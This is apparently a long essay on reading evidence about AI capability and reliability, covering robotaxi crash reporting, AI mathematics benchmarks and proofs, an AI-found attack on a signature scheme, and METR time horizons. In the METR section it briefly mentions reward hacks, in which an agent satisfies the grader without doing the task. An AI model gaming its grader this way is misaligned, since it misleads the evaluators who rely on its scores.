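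When the total stood at 380,000, Tesla's AI chief told investors that there had been "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported the claim). If "notable" had a clear meaning, this would support a rate below about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. But Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, include six driverless crashes in May and June alone. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, compiled most of the following figures from those reports:

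| What is counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "Notable incidents" in driverless cars, by Tesla's account | to July 2026 | 0 |
| Driverless crashes | May and June 2026 | 6 |
| Driverless crashes | May to September 2026 | 24 |
| Crashes with a remote employee driving | since 22 January 2026 | 3 |
| Driverless crashes in which someone needed hospital care | to September 2026 | 1 |

The figure of "24" can mislead because NHTSA's definition of a crash includes very minor events. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes three involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi: one car touched an SUV at 0.4 mph, one hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another driver ran into the back of a third. Tesla can fairly say that few people would call these notable. But "zero" can mislead too, because a company that decides afterwards which incidents were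 notable can always report zero. Low-speed crashes can also be serious, and one at 5 mph in Austin put someone in hospital.

Remote driving again raises the question of what "without an intervention" means. The industry standard for automated driving separates remote assistance, in which a person advises a car that still drives itself, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes that happened while an employee was driving remotely, including two from before the cars went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, two rival robotaxi companies, describes a person driving remotely at the time of a crash.

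Loynds writes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This is to be expected, because a takeover that goes well does not produce a crash report. Successful takeovers are missing for the same reason that failed coast-to-coast trips are, and their absence makes the remote drivers look worse than they are. It also hides how often the cars need remote help. If a taxi gets stuck and a remote driver gets it to the passenger's hotel without a crash, the ride included an intervention but nothing notable enough to report.

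Crash reports for privately owned Teslas include some driver interventions and omit others. Carmakers must report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A driver who takes over ten seconds before hitting a wall therefore adds both an intervention and a reported crash, while one who takes over and misses the wall adds only an intervention. Tesla reported 236 such crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly figure, and four of them were fatal. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) matched the fatal crashes to news and police reports. Tesla redacted the descriptions of what happened, so outsiders can't tell from the filings how many of the crashes were the software's fault.

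The figure of 236 can't be converted to a rate without mileage. Tesla maintains that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Its critics reply that its method undercounts crashes, and that a human supervises FSD, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. Motorhead adds that driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag deployed rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads in the first nine months of 2026, compared with a year earlier. FSD subscriptions rose by 67%. That crashes rose faster than subscriptions suggests a worsening record, although subscribers may also be driving more miles each, and more of them in cities.

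Tesla's driverless taxis do not appear to have become less safe, contrary to Motorhead's headline claim. Crashes rose from six in the second quarter to 18 in the third, but 苏 reports that driverless mileage grew eightfold over the third quarter, which puts the total at the end of June at 250,000 miles or a little less. That works out to about one crash per 40,000 miles through June and one per nearly 100,000 miles from July to September. With so few crashes, the improvement could be partly luck.

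Waymo offers the best comparison because it has driven so much further. Its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. That implies about 185 injury crashes, or one per 1.5 million miles, including crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo calculates the comparison itself, but from crashes that it also reports to the regulator. The results are limited to city roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, because its cars drive only there (Quartz, 2026).

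At Waymo's rate, Tesla's 2 million driverless miles would have produced about 1.4 injury crashes. Motorhead mentions one, so this measure can't yet distinguish the two companies. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have had between seven and eight over the same distance. Tesla does better here than its critics usually allow, but the result depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Kalra and Paddock's national rate, which counts injured people and includes motorway miles, gives about 1.5 injured people. Tesla's service has also often kept to the outskirts of cities, where the roads may be easier. Loynds lists a Cybercab crash at 53 mph for which Tesla gave the injuries as "unknown".

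These counts miss some failures. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles and records no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, the cars may have sped past schools on trips that Tesla, the regulator and the passengers would all have recorded as uneventful.

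The driving term in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet requires fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, or fewer than 20 over 2 million miles. The driverless fleet had 24 reported crashes, which would be too many if they all counted, but at least some were another driver's fault. Every trip a car could not finish without a remote driver would also count against Tesla, as would a gross case of speeding past a school. The fleet has now driven far enough to test the term, but the crash reports leave out too many of the mistakes it covers.

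## Mathematics, where one correct proof is enough

A correct proof found after a hundred failed attempts establishes a theorem as firmly as one found on the first attempt, and nobody has to find it again. Many claims about AI and mathematics are therefore existence claims, which one verified success settles. By contrast, Alex Roy's failed attempts to cross the country in a Tesla make his successful trip weaker evidence, because people want to know how the next drive will go.

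If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, a computer can check it with almost no human effort. Otherwise experts have to read it, which can take days.

### One right answer in eleven

Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish mathematician, wrote a problem for FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problem is in Tier 4, the hardest set, and its answer is one large integer. In early 2026, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on it eleven times, each time from a fresh start, and one run got the right answer.

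In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki divided his own solution into seven steps and gave each run a point for every step it fully discovered. The successful run scored 7, while the other ten averaged 2.2, with a best score of 4.5. Every run made at least some progress on the first two steps, but only the successful one fully found the last, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation. Of the failed runs, three extrapolated from small cases and overshot the answer by 6.4% to 6.8%, and two answered zero.

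Someone who didn't know the answer would have struggled to tell which run was right. The successful run's result was labelled "our best guess", and the failed runs' results were also hedged. Taking the most common answer would help the accountant with forty receipts, but it would have failed here because two runs gave zero and only one gave the right number. Epoch AI could identify the correct run because Naskręcki had already solved the problem.

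He was still deeply impressed. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem* (Garry's List, 2026) quotes posts in which he called the solution his "personal move 37", after a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. He also warned that one success may mark only the frontier of progress, "not a core capability of every run". One success in eleven runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%. If the rate is one in eleven, a user would need 32 runs for a 95% chance of at least one right answer.

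### Single runs and problems solved at least once

In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives three different counts for the 48 problems then in Tier 4:

| What counts as solved | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, in a single run | 18 | 38% |
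| GPT-5.4, in at least one of ten runs | 18 | 38% |
| Any model, in any run so far | 20 | 42% |

The single-run score is the relevant one for someone who plans to ask once and use the answer. The ten-run score, a pass@10, is for someone who can check ten answers and keep the right one. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 both have 38% in the table, but GPT-5.4's figure is a pass@10, so a user needs a way to check its answers to benefit from it.

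A single-run score also doesn't show which problems the model will solve next time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of the older GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight different problems in total, so they had only four in common.

The number of problems that any model has ever solved, which Epoch AI has jokingly called "pass@the-kitchen-sink", combines results from many models, so it doesn't describe a system that anyone can use. On a fixed set of problems, it can only rise as people run more models. But it has been a good guide to what the next model will solve in a single run. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that any earlier model had ever solved. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved 17 of 18. These results support Naskręcki's prediction that "early birds" like his eleventh run are a sign of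 what later models will do consistently.

More attempts don't always help. In an earlier experiment on FrontierMath, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times, and those runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows for any success rate above zero, but on many problems the rate was too low for 32 runs to make a difference.

Automatic grading also depends on a correct answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so all the scores above come from a version with known mistakes. If the key to a problem was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly would have scored 0 on it every time.

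Epoch AI also keeps a set of unsolved problems. When it tested GPT-5.4 Pro on them, the model solved none. Then two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the same model to solve one, as Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports. When Epoch AI tried the problem again with its own software, three other models solved it at least some of the time.

### First Proof and the word "autonomously"

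A correct proof doesn't show who found it. This became a problem for First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on results they have proved but not yet published. Its stated aim, quoted in Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, is to assess how well AI systems can "autonomously solve research-level math questions".

In February 2026, First Proof's organisers published ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. The rules prohibited human mathematical input, but the organisers could not enforce this. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

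OpenAI's entry shows the difficulty. Its staff spent a week working with unreleased models, using feedback from human experts, and chose the best of a few attempts by their own judgment. The company first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right. OpenAI (2026) later withdrew its claim for one and estimated that at least five were right. In the organisers' tests, public models had produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct.

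An expert who points out an error has arguably helped with the mathematics, but it is less clear whether telling the model to try again counts as help. Even someone who only chooses which proof to submit makes a difference, because they select among attempts, as the oracle does in pass@k. The finished proof would look the same in every case, so the organisers had to control how the systems produced their entries.

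For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system started on a fresh cloud computer, received ten new problems in a file, and had 24 hours to write its solutions with no further interaction. The organisers published the logs. They describe autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

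They also had to decide what counted as the system, and they allowed harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models and may have them check each other's work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro entered without one. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built a harness called ProofCouncil around the same model, with a "council" of other models to consult when it got stuck. No person took part once the run began, so both could count as autonomous.

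The second round admitted only publicly available models, so that other mathematicians could use what the organisers had tested. Castelvecchi (2026) noted in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this excluded Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The controls made the second round better evidence about autonomy than the first, but it couldn't show what the strongest systems could do.

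Even in mathematics, graders may have to define "correct". Thirty mathematicians graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and passed those that were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor, the organisers asked if they would trust another specialist to fix it without checking the correction themselves. Some solutions fell close to this line, so *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) credits ProofCouncil with six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five. Castelvecchi credits ProofCouncil with six.

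The scores come from problems harder than those mathematicians usually meet in their work. Before choosing the ten, the organisers tried candidate problems on several models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any problem in the final set. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical fault. Someone interested in its mathematical ability might want to give it another try at the tenth, but a user would have been left without a proof.

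First Proof (2026) reported a third round in October, again with one attempt per problem and no human input. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, solved nine of ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. With only ten problems, a gap of two could be luck, but each problem was solved by at least one system.

### What 372 results out of 4,000 problems show

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

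When OpenAI released ten results from another model in August, it didn't say how many problems it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) pointed out at the time. A mathematics forum user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that it had tried about 500. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. If the rumour was right and each failure cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per result.

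For anyone who wants to use the October theorems, the 3,600 or so failures don't matter if the proofs are correct. One manuscript runs to 199 pages and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the interesting zeros on a line where a quantity called the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians could rule out only a thin, narrowing sliver. The Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines long, so a mathematician can quickly confirm that the computer checked the right claim. (By early December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, also in Lean, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* notes.)

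*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. In November, the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* put the share of papers with machine-checkable proofs at about 45%.

The other papers depend on human readers to find errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Another 14 needed repairs. Nobody can read 722 research papers in a day, so the three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, don't give an error rate.

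A claim about the model has to take into account all 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed. The model made progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI counts 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000. With so many problems, random error is small. If the 4,000 were a random sample of a larger collection, the rate of progress over that collection would be between about 8% and 10%.

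A mathematician with a new problem still can't assume a 9% chance, because the rate varies with the kind of problem. The proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems have ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the success rate on them was 18%, about twice the overall rate. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. Without knowing how the company chose the problems each time, nobody can tell which of these rates applies to a new problem.

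The amount of effort per problem is also unclear. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent about 32 hours per result, including failures.

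Outsiders can't measure the rate because OpenAI has not released the model. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on such closed systems, and OpenAI declined. Anyone can check a published proof, but the outcome of a bet such as Marcus and Brundage's, which requires success on 20 papers out of 20, depends on how the system performs on papers it hasn't seen.

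Other researchers have published success rates on open problems under clearer conditions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, with Lean checking every proof. The agent cost a few hundred dollars per problem to run. At $300 per problem attempted, each solution would cost about $12,000. *FrontierMath Erdős* tests every model on the same open problems in the same harness, with no human guidance, so its results include the failures.

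### An attack has to work only once

One success can also be enough to do damage. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it. It was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026).

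Halving a key's strength in bits makes it far more than twice as easy to break. Breaking a key of 128-bit strength takes about 2^128 steps, while 64-bit strength takes about 2^64, or 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real signatures at risk.

The designers of a signature scheme in effect claim that nobody will ever forge a signature with the resources an attacker could have. For HAWK, two years of failed attacks supported that claim until one successful attack refuted it. Willison quotes a prompt in which a person told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". First Proof would not have allowed that prompt, but a weakness is just as serious whether or not a person helped the model find it.

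Criminals and spies also benefit from easy verification. The test for a valid signature is public, so they can check each forgery and discard those that fail. Suppose a model found an attack like the one on HAWK once in every hundred attempts, and each attempt cost $100,000. Finding one would cost $10 million on average, which some governments would pay. In a security assessment, a low success rate may therefore not mean that the risk is low.

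### When the cost of checking matters

If a company tries 4,000 problems and publishes only the 372 successes, readers who don't know about the rest will think the model is far more reliable than it is. The missing failures are a good reason to doubt claims about the model, but not to doubt the theorems. A user who can check every answer automatically may not mind the failures if the computing is cheap.

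When people have to do the checking, failures become expensive. If producing an attempt costs g, checking it costs v, and the attempt is correct with probability p, then on average

cost per correct proof = (g + v)/p

The second round of First Proof gives a rough value for v. Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. The next table applies this figure to three success rates from this section, assuming experts check every attempt by hand.

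| Success rate per attempt | Expert-days of checking per correct proof |
|---|---|
| 7 in 10 (GPT-6 Astra on First Proof) | 2 |
| 1 in 11 (GPT-5.4 on Naskręcki's problem) | 17 |
| 9 in 353 (the agent on Erdős problems) | 60 |

Whether it is worth spending 17 days sorting through AI proofs depends on how long the problem would take a person. Larry Guth, who contributed a geometry problem to the second round, spent about a third of his working time on it for two weeks, or three to four days in all. A mathematician who could solve it that quickly would lose time by sorting through AI proofs. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy needed four to five months for their problem, so 17 days of sorting would have saved them months. With Lean, checking the proofs takes almost no effort in either case, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

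Wrong proofs can also take a long time to check. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions tended to spell out the routine parts in detail and rush through the hardest steps, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Referees make mistakes too, so some wrong proofs may be published. Suppose referees accept every correct proof but also one wrong proof in twenty. If seven attempts in ten are correct, about 2% of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If only one in eleven is correct, there will be twenty wrong proofs for every two correct ones. On average, referees will accept one of those twenty, so a third of the accepted proofs will be wrong. A reader who has only a referee's word for a proof therefore has good reason to ask how many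 attempts the referee rejected.

A system could reduce the burden by not answering when it is likely to be wrong. First Proof began deducting points for incorrect answers in its third round to encourage this. Abstaining only helps if the system can detect its likely errors, and GPT-5.4 was uncertain about Naskręcki's problem even when it had the right answer.

Another option is to pay for more automated checking before a person sees anything. ProofCouncil's run in the third round cost $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. For $1,888, a mathematician could have run Astra on all ten problems about fifty times and might well have found more correct proofs than its first run produced. But one expert would have needed about three years to referee the resulting 500 or so proofs, at a day and a half each.

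## METR's time horizons and the choice of success rate

A mathematician deciding whether to sort through AI proofs has to weigh how often the system succeeds against how much human work a success would save. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, combines the two in one figure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is several times shorter. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's latest results, and the "can" in its title presumably refers to a 50% success rate.

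### From timed tasks to a horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

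The people timed on the tasks usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and neither has seen the project before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

The agent then makes six independent runs at each task, about 1,000 in all, and a program grades them. METR's staff also look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. Finally, they fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length. It can be written as

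P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^b)

where t is the human time, T50 is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which works out at T50 × (1/4)^(1/b). A flatter curve means a bigger gap between the two horizons.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

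A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model always does half of the two-hour tasks, or that it does each of them half the time. METR's data fall in between. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that METR uses this split as a rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% horizon. He points out that more attempts help with the mixed third, but that a company still needs people for the third the AI never completes. "Every time" here covers only a handful of runs, and six successes in six runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

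### Horizons too long to measure

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twelve times the lower one, a difference of roughly 13 months of progress at the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks that the model failed. To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for the long ones were more often guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its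 hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress on this measure has since become almost twice as fast. In November, METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, puts the time horizons of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week.

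METR has also been using evidence besides time horizons. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model.

### The constant-hazard model

A horizon at one success rate does not determine the horizon at another. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to get from one to the other in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that for every minute of work a task would take a person, the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it stays constant, the agent's success rate on a task of length t is

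P(success) = 0.5^(t/T50)

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The success rate halves with every two hours added to the task, so the 50% horizon is a half-life. Ord attributes this to long tasks being made up of many small ones, where an agent that fails any small task fails the whole.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate s:

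horizon at s = T50 × log(s)/log(0.5)

If a model is equally likely to fail at each moment of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about 1.4%. A model that succeeds at two-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes.

The first prediction can be checked against METR's 2025 measurements, which the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed for two models:

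| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |

Both measured ratios are well below 32%. The models failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict from their 50% horizons. But METR's fitted curve also has them succeeding more often on long ones. At about nine hours, or four times its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would succeed 6% of the time with a constant hazard and 24% of the time on METR's curve. (METR's suite had few tasks that long, so the 24% depends heavily on the shape of the curve.)

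This is still consistent with each task having a constant hazard, because the hazard may differ between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and nine hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 150 minutes and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Failures on the harder half bring the overall success rate below 80% early, while successes on the easier half keep it from falling as quickly on longer tasks. The split of METR's tasks into thirds that are always, sometimes and never completed suggests that their hazards vary in this way.

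Some failures may also have little to do with task length. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions. An agent that misreads a request at the start can fail a ten-minute task as easily as a ten-hour one, and a constant-hazard model does not account for this.

Using human time to measure difficulty may be part of the problem too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Both 80% horizons in the table fall in this range, where a small change in a model's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes. The finding also implies that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller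 achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

The mismatch matters most at high success rates, where people usually have to extrapolate the horizon. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes with a constant hazard, but 29 seconds on METR's curve. Both figures are extrapolations, and a user who needs 99% reliability could not tell from the 50% horizon which is closer to the truth.

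### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

The usual argument for expecting trouble on long tasks, as with long A::B puzzles, is that small errors compound. An agent that makes one fatal error per 100 steps finishes a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Wiblin thinks this is why coding agents seemed to become useful so suddenly in late 2025. In his view, once the chance of an error at each step had fallen far enough, delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it yourself.

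But the argument assumes that every error is fatal. Programmers make mistakes constantly and still finish their programs, because the code crashes or fails a test and they fix it. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and notices and repairs it with probability r, then its chance of finishing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that makes one error per 100 steps and repairs 90% of them finishes the 1,000-step task 37% of the time. It makes about ten errors in the process, so it would almost always fail a test that stopped at the first error. Raising its repair rate to 99% would raise its success rate to 90%, even if it made errors just as often.

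The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take and the new errors they can introduce. It also assumes that the agent can detect the mistake and undo it. A failing unit test makes both fairly easy, but an agent often can't undo a mistaken refund.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took repair much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, or about twelve days at one move a second.

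The system used a fresh call to a language model for every move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly.

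The arithmetic of voting explains how a small model could manage this. If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other (the worst case), then the chance that the right answer first gets ahead by k votes is

P(right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose that single answers are right 99% of the time. The next table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

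| Votes ahead needed | Wrong moves expected | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10,500 | practically 0% |
| 2 | about 107 | practically 0% |
| 3 | about 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | about 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about a hundred times rarer, but a lead of four needs only about four calls per move on average. Voting makes errors more likely if the model is wrong more often than right. It also relies on errors being independent, so extra votes don't help with positions where the model consistently makes the same mistake.

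The run shows that a system made of error-prone calls can get through more than a million dependent steps. By the rule of three, it also supports an error rate after voting of less than about three per million moves. But it was only one trial of the whole puzzle, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would finish without an error.

Most long tasks are harder to divide into steps like these. Every move in the puzzle has one right answer, so the system can compare votes automatically, and the researchers supplied the strategy. METR excludes work that people could easily divide into independent parts, so it counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that nobody could have listed beforehand. Ten agents might propose ten different repairs, several of which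 work, so their votes would be hard to count.

### Which success rate should be the headline?

METR leads with 50% because a test gives the most precise estimate near the middle of the curve, where both successes and failures are common. Near 99%, almost every run succeeds, so the estimate depends on a few failures. As with the legal briefs, it would take about 300 trials without a failure to support a success rate above 99% at even one task length.

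Faulty tasks distort measured horizons most at high success rates. Suppose that 2% of the tasks are impossible because of a broken file or a wrong answer key, and that the agent has a constant hazard of failure on the rest. The measured 50% horizon is then 3% too short and the 80% horizon 9% too short. There is no measurable 99% horizon, because no agent can succeed on more than 98% of the tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR removed flawed tasks in its 2026 revision of the suite, and other agent benchmarks have also had grading errors.

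METR also argues that measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks, which are hard to design and time. This objection is weaker now than it was for GPT-5. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under the constant-hazard model, or about 9 minutes with GPT-5's flatter curve. METR could time tasks of that length, but it would still need many more of them, and nearly all would have to be free of faults.

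The case for a higher threshold comes from the people who would use the AI. Wiblin calls 50% "somewhat arbitrary" and argues that a company replacing its whole staff would have to wait for several more doublings. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the wait is easy to calculate:

| Success rate needed | Wait, with a constant hazard | Wait, with GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
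| 80% | 6 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 29 months |

If models can now succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a week, then in about two years they might succeed 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have. If that holds, the choice of success rate affects when models reach a given horizon, but not how fast horizons grow. The assumption is least certain at 99%, because nobody has measured the trend there.

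For other purposes, even a 50% success rate is too strict a requirement. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative. OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on only 9% of the problems it tried, but the resulting theorems were still valuable.

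No single threshold suits both a mathematician with a proof checker and a company sending refunds. Reporting the 50% and 80% horizons together is a reasonable compromise, because the ratio between them shows how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which the 50% horizon alone doesn't show.

### How far the horizons carry over to real work

Several critics in 2026 accepted the choice of threshold but questioned the human completion times used to measure the horizons. METR fits its curve as if these times were exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including their uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates the length of a task, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference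 between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

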